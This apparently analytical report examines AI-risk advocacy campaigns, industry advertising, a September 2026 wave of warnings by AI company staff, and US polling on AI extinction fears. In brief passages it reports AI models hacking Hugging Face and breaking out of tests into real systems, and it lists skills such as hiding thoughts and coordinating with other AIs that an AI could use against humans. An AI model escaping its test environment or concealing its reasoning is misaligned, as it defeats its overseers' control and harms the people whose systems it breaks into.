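Counting what viewers do would avoid some of these problems. The video "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You" linked to ControlAI's tool for writing to politicians and was entirely about sending the email. It led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about one for every 40 views. An animated film made with ControlAI got 1.4 million views but apparently led to far fewer emails. A campaign meant to get people to act may therefore do better with a small audience and a single request, though people who choose to watch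 such a video are probably more willing to act than most.

Abramovitch and Chen called their work a first attempt and didn't want it to cause large shifts in funding. Even so, Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* used 120 viewer minutes per dollar to justify paying twenty creators for three months, and called this "attention arbitrage".

### From lawmakers' offices to cinema screens

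ControlAI uses the public to support its work with legislators. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, describes informing millions of people, helping tens of thousands of them write to their representatives, and briefing those representatives. ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and more than 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada support its campaign. It partly credits the thousands of messages they received. A legislator who hears the argument from a lobbyist and then gets letters about it from constituents has reason to think people would notice a vote on it. However, neither Britain nor Canada has passed the ban ControlAI wants.

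The Future of Life Institute chose a broader theme for its own advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human". The name doesn't refer to AI or extinction, and it could apply to a child's friendships or a writer's job as easily as to human survival. The broad theme suits a group that organizes coalitions, but people learn less from it about what the institute fears most.

MIRI took the opposite approach in November 2026 with donotaccept.ai, a campaign it made with the advertising agency Don't Panic. The name compares superintelligence to terms and conditions that people accept without reading. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said "the public never agreed to the risks that come with it". MIRI planned to show the campaign's video in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York.

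A LessWrong user, rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, doubted that the video would persuade anyone new. It says that superintelligence threatens everything people love, but doesn't define the word or explain why superintelligence would be dangerous. Some viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI. The critic did not object to using emotion, but thought the video attached it to the wrong thing. The video makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence without connecting the two.

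Caleb Biddulph replied that films like *The Terminator* have already made the connection, and that many people respond better when the explanation comes after the feeling. Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none, because people who never see an advertisement about a danger may assume that few others care about it. He has a point about common knowledge, since everyone in a cinema knows that the rest of the audience has seen the same warning, which isn't true of a video on a phone. But Battiston and colleagues note that reminders tend to fade faster than explanations, and this video leaves the explanation to a website that most viewers will never visit.

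### The industry's advertising

Opponents of strict AI laws were also paying for public attention. Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to Trump have backed super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections. The committees call safety advocates "doomers" who hold back American progress. *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, puts the committees' money at $140 million, nearly twenty times what MIRI spent in 2025, though they had not yet spent most of it.

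Build American AI, a nonprofit, supplied talking points for influencers. In April 2026 its marketing agency offered lifestyle creators $5,000 a video to talk about competition with China, with a preference for women with left-leaning audiences. One sample script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of technology companies, circulated a WIRED investigation that found two mothers with large Instagram followings praising American AI in posts they labeled as advertisements. Neither said who had paid for the posts. Safety groups also pay creators, so the payments alone are not scandalous, but viewers can't judge the motives behind a message without knowing who sponsored it.

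AI companies also advertised under their own names. In July 2026 Meta promised in a commercial that the "future is for everyone". Anthropic's commercial, shown during a World Cup quarterfinal, opened with a burning house. A voice asked, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cut to rows of gravestones. The slogan was "There's hope in hard questions". Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, saw this as an attempt to make Anthropic look like the responsible company, and Sam Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire". Wilkins (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Acted So Badly*, doubted that either commercial would win over people angry about data centers and lost jobs. Still, an AI company had used television to raise the same fear that MIRI wanted people to have, and it probably reached more viewers than MIRI's own videos do.

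*How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) argues that AI companies talk about future risks to distract from evidence of harm. It compares them with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who answered such evidence by calling for more research. Anthropic's commercial fits this theory fairly well, but the super PACs don't, since they are spending money to discredit the people who talk about extinction. When somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed "doomer" rhetoric. A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the industry is divided, and Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules.

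### Who pays for the warnings

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued in late 2025 that wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. He called their network the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025) and cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has traced much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a small group of donors.

The finances of MIRI support the part about donors. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists these gifts:

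| Source | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $10 million | 61% |
| One anonymous donor | $2.9 million | 18% |
| About 350 individual donors | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6 million | 10% |

Two people therefore gave almost four-fifths of the money. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to AI safety and the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The super PACs accuse the movement of seeking rules that would favor Anthropic, but that is a poor explanation for a gift to MIRI, which wants to stop all the AI companies, including Anthropic, and would make Anthropic's shares worth much less if it succeeded. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has a more plausible worry, that many safety advocates are too close to the companies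 and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them badly.

Sacks's other claim, that the donors created the distrust, is much weaker. For most of the past decade they paid for research and for access to elite institutions, not for advertising. Monmouth's poll of January 2023 found most Americans worried before any of these campaigns began. Many people also dislike AI for reasons that did not come from the donors, such as a data center planned near their homes.

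The source of a campaign's money matters when the campaigner claims to speak for the public, though it doesn't affect whether the danger is real. Nobody elected MIRI, ControlAI or the super PACs, and a few donors help decide which groups can afford to be heard. Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy endorsed the March declaration, told the Post that money on both sides had polarized the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from civil rights. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, expresses respect for people who sincerely fear extinction but criticizes groups that survey the public to find messages that will turn it against AI. This criticism applies to a campaign that talks about jobs because they test well while its organizers really care about extinction, but it hardly applies to MIRI, which puts its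 least popular claim in the title of its book.

Spending also had less influence on what people heard than either side might suppose. In September 2026 an unpaid post by Jacob Coxon, one of the AI company insiders who issued warnings that month, passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). That is about ten times the count for the most-watched video from any of these campaigns, though a view on a social network can mean only that someone scrolled past.

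## The warnings by AI company staff in September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test, the incident that horrified many participants in Engagious's dial tests. Within about a week, Anthropic announced that its own models had also broken out of a test and into real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That month, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had also signed, called for "extreme caution". After these warnings, an AI company employee resigned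 and reached far more people than the others had.

### Three days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build a self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", and that senior staff sounded calmer in the press than in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

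Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied less than 90 minutes later. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He also called the risk from current models low, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported but many other outlets left out.

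Hubinger's reply confirmed less than it seemed to. Coxon had described what his colleagues believed, and Hubinger agreed that they believed it. He did not endorse the date. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance for the decade would give this chance of extinction by the end of 2030, about 4.3 years away:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger thought present models posed little risk, so he presumably put more of the danger in the later years, which would make the figure for 2030 lower still. His estimate was also a minimum, so it doesn't give his exact view.

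Other staff joined in over the next two days. Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected several more of the posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that the fear was common among her peers. Alexander Turner, who studies whether warnings can teach models to misbehave and had left DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI did not know how likely literal extinction was, but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, formerly of DeepMind, worried instead about the power that a few laboratories were accumulating.

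On Wednesday night Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that today's models scared him less than the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent. The same day, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the 10% figure. He would not call it unreasonable, but said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, told CTV News that the number seemed to have been "thrown out for effect". By the weekend Coxon had gone further than his posts, telling the BBC that failing to slow down soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). His three years of training models gave him less authority to make this forecast than to report what his colleagues feared.

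The posts drew more than 100 million views overnight. *‘Really scary’: Experts weigh in on viral warning* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported nearly 160 million by Thursday evening, and the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gave 169 million on Sunday, so almost all of the views came in the first two days. Some reports treated the number of views as the number of people, but one person can account for several views.

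### Why this warning spread

More senior people had said much the same before Coxon, so his rank can't explain the attention his posts got. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares his posts with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which got about 1 million views.

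One difference was that people still working at Anthropic immediately and publicly agreed with Coxon. View counts provide some direct evidence that this mattered. When Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views, while the post he quoted had 24.1 million. Many people must have seen the warning first, or only, with an endorsement from the person responsible for solving the problem. But a reply to a post that is already spreading will also spread, so the numbers don't show how many people Coxon would have reached without Hubinger.

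The summer's incidents are another plausible reason. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that the Hugging Face hack gave people a concrete example of an AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. Engagious had already found that the same story made future dangers more believable to small groups of voters. Leike and Sharma had no such example to point to. This explanation has better support than most of the others, although nobody asked the people who shared Coxon's posts why they did.

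Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centers, which was widespread by September. Several pollsters found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma's warning got little attention. By September, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity rates. So many Americans were already unhappy with the industry, though they did not necessarily fear extinction.

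Journalists also mentioned that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A stock offering gives the financial press a reason to cover a resignation. In *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, Garfinkle (2026) expected the offerings to keep the fears in the news. Nobody has produced evidence that the offerings helped the posts spread initially.

Chance may explain much of why Coxon's warning spread. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describe a process called an availability cascade, in which people hear a claim, repeat it, and find it more plausible each time they hear it again. In a related process, an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgment because so many others seem to have decided. Each new person then adds to the apparent agreement without adding any evidence. A small early advantage, such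 as a well-known account reposting a message at the right moment, can decide which of two similar warnings spreads widely. Lichtenberg notes that cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against what Coxon said.

Some critics thought the spread was organized. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear was sincere but argues that he had belonged to a network of AI safety advocates before he joined either company, and that the network helped him choose when to speak out. Later that month the news site Pirate Wires cited unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm with AI safety clients had booked his interviews, although he had denied working with any outside organization. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026), a forum post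 by a user called SmokingJoe, preserves the site's announcement of the story. If the sources are right, professional help could explain how he got onto television so fast, but it explains much less about the 100 million views, most of which came before the interviews.

### "This is not a marketing stunt"

Coxon included that sentence because he knew many readers would share a suspicion from 2023, that companies benefit when people think their product is powerful enough to end the world. The executives who signed the one-sentence statement in May 2023 were all selling such products and went on building them. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had criticized the pause letter for "AI hype", although many of its signatories had nothing to sell.

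Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies asking investors for so much money have to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Serazio thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not anyone intends it. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, is harsher, describing a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story the industry has imposed on everyone else.

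These critics claim that the people giving the warnings don't mean them, and that the warnings help the companies even when people do mean them. The two claims need different evidence.

Several staff answered the first claim. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he expected many colleagues would do the same. "We are actually just fucking scared," he added. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that everyone will die would readily make that trade, so a sincere person would say this. It is also easy to say, because nobody can offer Thomas the trade. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would give up their shares once the offering made them rich.

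People's actions are better evidence of whether the warnings were marketing. Coxon left two months before his equity vested, according to an account that circulated at the time and that Goertzel repeats. Hubinger told tens of millions of people that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem, which is an unlikely way to advertise a company that presents itself as the careful one. A few days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. OpenAI may have had other reasons to postpone the offering, but the decision is hard to reconcile with a campaign to sell shares. Serazio's own research is also evidence against the marketing explanation. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so Anthropic's July commercial, which showed gravestones, seems to have been unusual.

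The second claim is harder to dismiss. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, accepts Coxon's testimony about what staff believe and defends him against false stories about his career. But Marcus thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors add billions each time somebody says that AI will kill everyone. Fear of AI did help DeepMind and OpenAI raise early money, which gives his view some support, but the evidence for 2026 is thin. Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest offering on record, and the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the shares rose 17% on the first day. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. But Fortune reported that month that Anthropic's quarterly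 revenue had grown from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, which would be reason enough to buy the shares even if nobody had issued a warning.

Some politicians had the opposite complaint. In October Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to his "alarmist approach" before the offering. Moreno called Amodei's comments "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*).

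### A warning without a plan

Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, thought Coxon was more likely to cause anxiety than change. Coxon named no project that regulators could stop and no executive who had ignored a warning, published no internal messages, and proposed no law. A friend who covers the arts had asked Forlini what to do about the apocalypse, and Forlini found no answer in Coxon's posts. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

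Part of this criticism is unfair, because an employee who published confidential messages could expect a lawsuit, and Coxon was describing a danger from systems that do not exist yet, so there can be no screenshots of it. He also identified, in his remark to CNN, something a law could restrict, which is the use of AI to improve AI. Marcus's better complaint is that neither Coxon nor anyone else has explained convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from seeking power to killing every person.

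Bill Joy's essay in 2000 had also left ordinary readers with nothing to do, and the alarm faded. This time other people had proposals ready. On 12 September Amodei, who said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", published "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Grech (2026) summarizes it in *Dario Is Right*, Amodei wanted companies to slow the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it, so that safety work could catch up. He also wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries to coordinate, and eventually a global agreement that included China. Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, went much further in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in TIME on 23 September, and argued that governments should ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning. PauseAI had argued that campaigners need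 an organization and a demand before an opportunity arrives. Both of these demands appeared within 15 days of Coxon's posts.

### The political aftermath

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had opposed AI regulation because he thought it would help China, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister, Darren Jones, called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour member of Parliament proposed a ban on "out-of-control" AI development. The posts by Coxon and Hubinger prompted these statements but did not lead to any law.

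The warnings gave the bills in Congress publicity and may have won them some votes, but did not produce them. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the warnings on 9 September and promised legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had already announced that bill the week before Coxon resigned. Members of the House had also introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) described that act the day after the posts, too soon for it to have been drafted in response.

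The one change Anthropic and OpenAI made was to admit independent evaluators. Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from the evaluation group METR had employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four outside groups, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies can remove some confidential material from what the evaluators publish. Amodei wrote his essay four days after Coxon's posts and discussed them in public, so the posts probably affected its timing. But Anthropic's co-founders had already called for pacing in July, so he might have proposed the same thing anyway.

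President Trump rejected the idea, saying that slowing down would help China. On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He still met AI executives at the White House on 29 September, amid calls for a slowdown (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Trump felt he had to answer the argument, whereas his predecessor's press secretary had laughed at it in 2023.

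More experts spoke out in the following weeks. Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, though he did not claim that the number was precise. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), he argued that experts will not settle their basic disagreements until it is too late, so governments have to act without waiting for them. He thought an AI would need only four skills to kill all humans: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AIs. Companies train models for abilities very close to these. Irving's list partly answers Marcus, but it does not show that these skills would be enough to kill everyone.

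On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders. Those warnings go back years, so the nonprofits did not need Coxon to make their case. The suit makes it harder to argue that the warnings are only marketing, because the plaintiffs are using them as evidence against the companies.

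Six days later, and one day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Coxon had written something similar. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker among the signers, and the center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signers want AI to advance faster and others want it to stop. They could agree that Anthropic does not do what it says without agreeing about extinction, so the signatures are poor evidence of how many people share Coxon's fear.

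That fear had little visible effect on the midterm elections on 3 November. A few candidates used the warnings, including William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, who borrowed Coxon's phrase about gambling and called for a pause on both AI models and data centers. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. But opponents of the projects talked about utility bills, water and air pollution, and anger about data centers had helped Lawrence win his primary in August, a month before Coxon resigned.

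## Public opinion in 2026 and how it got there

Even before Coxon resigned, Americans had begun to name AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction much more often. Concern about extinction fell and then recovered, while concern about AI in general has hardly moved since 2023. Our World in Data points out that few surveys about AI give comparable figures over many years, so the best evidence for these trends comes from a few questions that pollsters have repeated in the same words.

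### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory has put its open question about likely causes of extinction to five samples of Americans since December 2022. The share who named AI has gone up every time:

| Survey | Named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| August 2026 | 34% |

The last rise is ten points in eight months. If 300 people answered each time, the standard error of the difference between those two surveys is

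sqrt(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300) ≈ 0.037

or 3.7 points, which gives a margin of error of about 7.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though the true figure could be as low as 3 points or as high as 17. Coxon's posts can't explain it either, because the survey took place in August.

The Observatory suggests that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years, and perhaps as fast as after ChatGPT's launch. It has grown by 1.25 points a month since December 2025, compared with 0.45 in the twenty months before that and 1.25 in early 2023. The acceleration is much less certain than the rise itself, because small survey errors change these rates a lot. If the true share in December 2025 was 27%, which is well within that survey's margin of error, the rate since then would be about 0.9 points a month and the rate before it about 0.6.

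The participants came from Prolific's opt-in panel, so the 34% may not hold for the country as a whole. The Observatory's author adds that some people did not take every question seriously, and does not find the number very meaningful by itself. AI-written answers could also distort it. Suppose there were none in December and 6% in August, the higher of the two rates that Langer cited, and that every one of them named AI. The measured share would then have risen from 24% to

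0.94 × 24% + 6% ≈ 29%

without any change in what people thought. Even this extreme case explains only about half of the rise.

Another poll suggests that national awareness is lower. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. Robots or AI came fifth with 16%, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without a list, although more people usually name AI when it is listed. YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each, which explains part of the difference. Prolific's members may also have heard more about AI than most people. Some have read extinction warnings in studies by researchers such as Hoes and Gilardi, who recruited there. Such a bias could produce a rise in measured awareness only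 if it grew over time.

### Concern that fell and came back

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans whether they are concerned about AI ending the human race. The share who were concerned had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, MarketingProfs reported. YouGov (2025) then found it rising again, and by spring 2026 it was back near its 2023 level in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026).

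| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the eight-point recovery since March 2025. But concern was no higher in spring 2026 than three years earlier, while the share of people who named AI unprompted had doubled by December 2025. One likely explanation is that many people in 2023 found the danger believable once a pollster mentioned it, and more of them now think of it on their own. This is an inference, because the two series come from different panels.

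Concern also changed greatly within age groups, even though the total stayed stable. Between April 2023 and spring 2026, the share who were concerned fell from 60% to 43% among adults under 30 and rose from 30% to 44% among those 65 and older. Yet Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that young adults' concern about AI in daily life was still rising, as was their worry about jobs, which can grow even as worry about the end of the world declines.

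Concern about extinction is also weaker than concern about most other harms. In the 2026 YouGov survey, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 63% about deepfakes, 57% about a decline of human oversight in decision-making and 45% about the loss of jobs. Respondents concerned about oversight could have been thinking of the loss of control that MIRI warns about or, just as easily, of a computer that turns down loan applications. Those concerned about extinction may think it is likely, or may think it would be so terrible that even a tiny chance worries them.

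The steadiest series of polls is Pew Research Center's (2026), which covers attitudes to AI in general. Pew has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, most recently surveying 3,488 adults in June 2026. The share who were mainly concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period. Unlike YouGov and Prolific, Pew recruits its panel at random, so its results are the most reliable of the three. In its surveys, most of the change in the general mood happened within about eight months of ChatGPT's release.

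### A gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around September 2026, put the figures at 44% for conservatives and 61% for liberals. Advocates had long feared that a public campaign would turn one side against them. Such a backlash would have made conservatives less worried, but their answers hardly changed.

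The parties were closer together that spring. On the same question, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a gap that could be due to chance. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a much wider gap in a poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Four days before the poll began, President Trump had rejected the case for slowing down, and some of his supporters may have followed him. But the question covered risks of every kind, and counting only the strongest answer can show a gap that a milder question would miss.

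Whether concern about AI looks partisan also depends on which other risks a survey lists. When YouGov let people choose up to three causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI. More than half of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, which few Republicans picked.

Some evidence points to a smaller divide. In a small Clearer Thinking study, political views had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and all the factors in the statistical model together explained only 8% of the differences between people. Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In an NBC News poll that The Greek Courier (2026) reprinted in March, 20% of voters said Republicans were better at handling AI and 19% said Democrats, while 33% thought neither was good at it.

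### What produced 27%, 63% and 73%

One-off polls in 2026 varied much more in their results than the repeated ones. The Argument's survey of registered voters, reported by Jain, is at the low end, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the highest figure. A poll by the company Public First for Politico falls between them and is the source of the headline figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

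| Poll | What it asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat |

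(The questions in the table are shortened.)

The Argument's pollsters set a high bar by asking whether extinction was "likely." If Evan Hubinger's September estimate meant a number close to 10%, he would have to answer that it was not, and they would count him with the people who see no danger at all.

A Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) breaks down the Politico result: 17% thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, 46% saw a substantial or moderate risk, 15% saw a small one and 7% saw none. It is much easier to accept that the risk is "moderate" than that destruction is almost certain, since someone who thinks the chance is 5% could reasonably call that moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went well beyond these figures, because people can see a moderate risk in something without being terrified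 of it. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described the same poll more accurately.

Quinnipiac's wording is weaker still, because a thing that "could potentially threaten" survival need not be likely to end it. The available answers mattered too. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% said they were not sure how concerned they were, whereas only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. If YouGov had left out the unsure, its 45% would have become

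45 / (100 − 18) ≈ 55%

This accounts for ten points of the 28-point gap between the two polls. The rest could come from the wording, the different ways the pollsters reached people, or the news in September. One poll of each kind isn't enough to separate these causes.

### Whether September changed minds

Measuring the effect of Coxon's posts would require asking the same question about extinction shortly before and after 8 September. Neither Politico's nor Quinnipiac's published figures on extinction include this comparison. The closest substitute is Quinnipiac's question about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm and 34% more good, little changed from March. This is some evidence against a sweeping change of mood, since both the Hugging Face incident and the warnings came between the two polls. But Coxon wasn't talking about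 daily life, and someone who already expected more harm than good could have become afraid of extinction that week without changing their answer.

YouGov's report on its late September poll found concern "rising quickly", though the summer's incidents, and not only the warnings, could have caused the rise. The best baseline for future comparison may be the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which uses a probability-based panel. It put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to a similar number in June and July. A third wave would show what had changed since the summer.

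It is even less clear whether any effect lasted. Politico's poll began five days after Coxon resigned, and Quinnipiac published its results within about three weeks. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) is from 5 November, but it covers society in general and can't show whether people were still thinking about extinction.

### A fear that rarely becomes a priority

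Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. As a share of the 27% who expected extinction, this is

2 / 27 ≈ 7%

which is hardly more than the 6% among voters as a whole. Thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity made almost no difference to whether people treated it as a political priority. It also means that about two-thirds of the voters who did make AI a priority did not think extinction was likely. They presumably cared more about jobs, data centers or children. The exact figures depend on rounding, but the pattern would survive it.

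This result is a serious problem for campaigners who expect belief to lead to political pressure. Some respondents may have said "likely" without much thought. Others may not see how voting could reduce the danger, or may have more urgent worries, such as paying rent. Jain suggests that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives, and compares it to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion. Polls did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans until it happened. Abortion, however, was already a familiar political issue with large organizations on both sides. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a priority, which is close to the argument that events, rather than essays, change public opinion.

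Even people who worry about AI may not have in mind the danger that MIRI describes. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about AI agents doing so by themselves, and 52% chose misuse by humans while 33% chose AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because Quinnipiac made people choose and someone can fear both.

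### Broad support for slowing down

People can support rules for AI without making it a priority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Distrust is probably part of the reason, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also found Americans more inclined to slow AI than to stop it. Amodei's call for pacing was therefore closer to the most common view than ControlAI's call for a ban on superintelligence, although the 30% may include people who would support a long halt.

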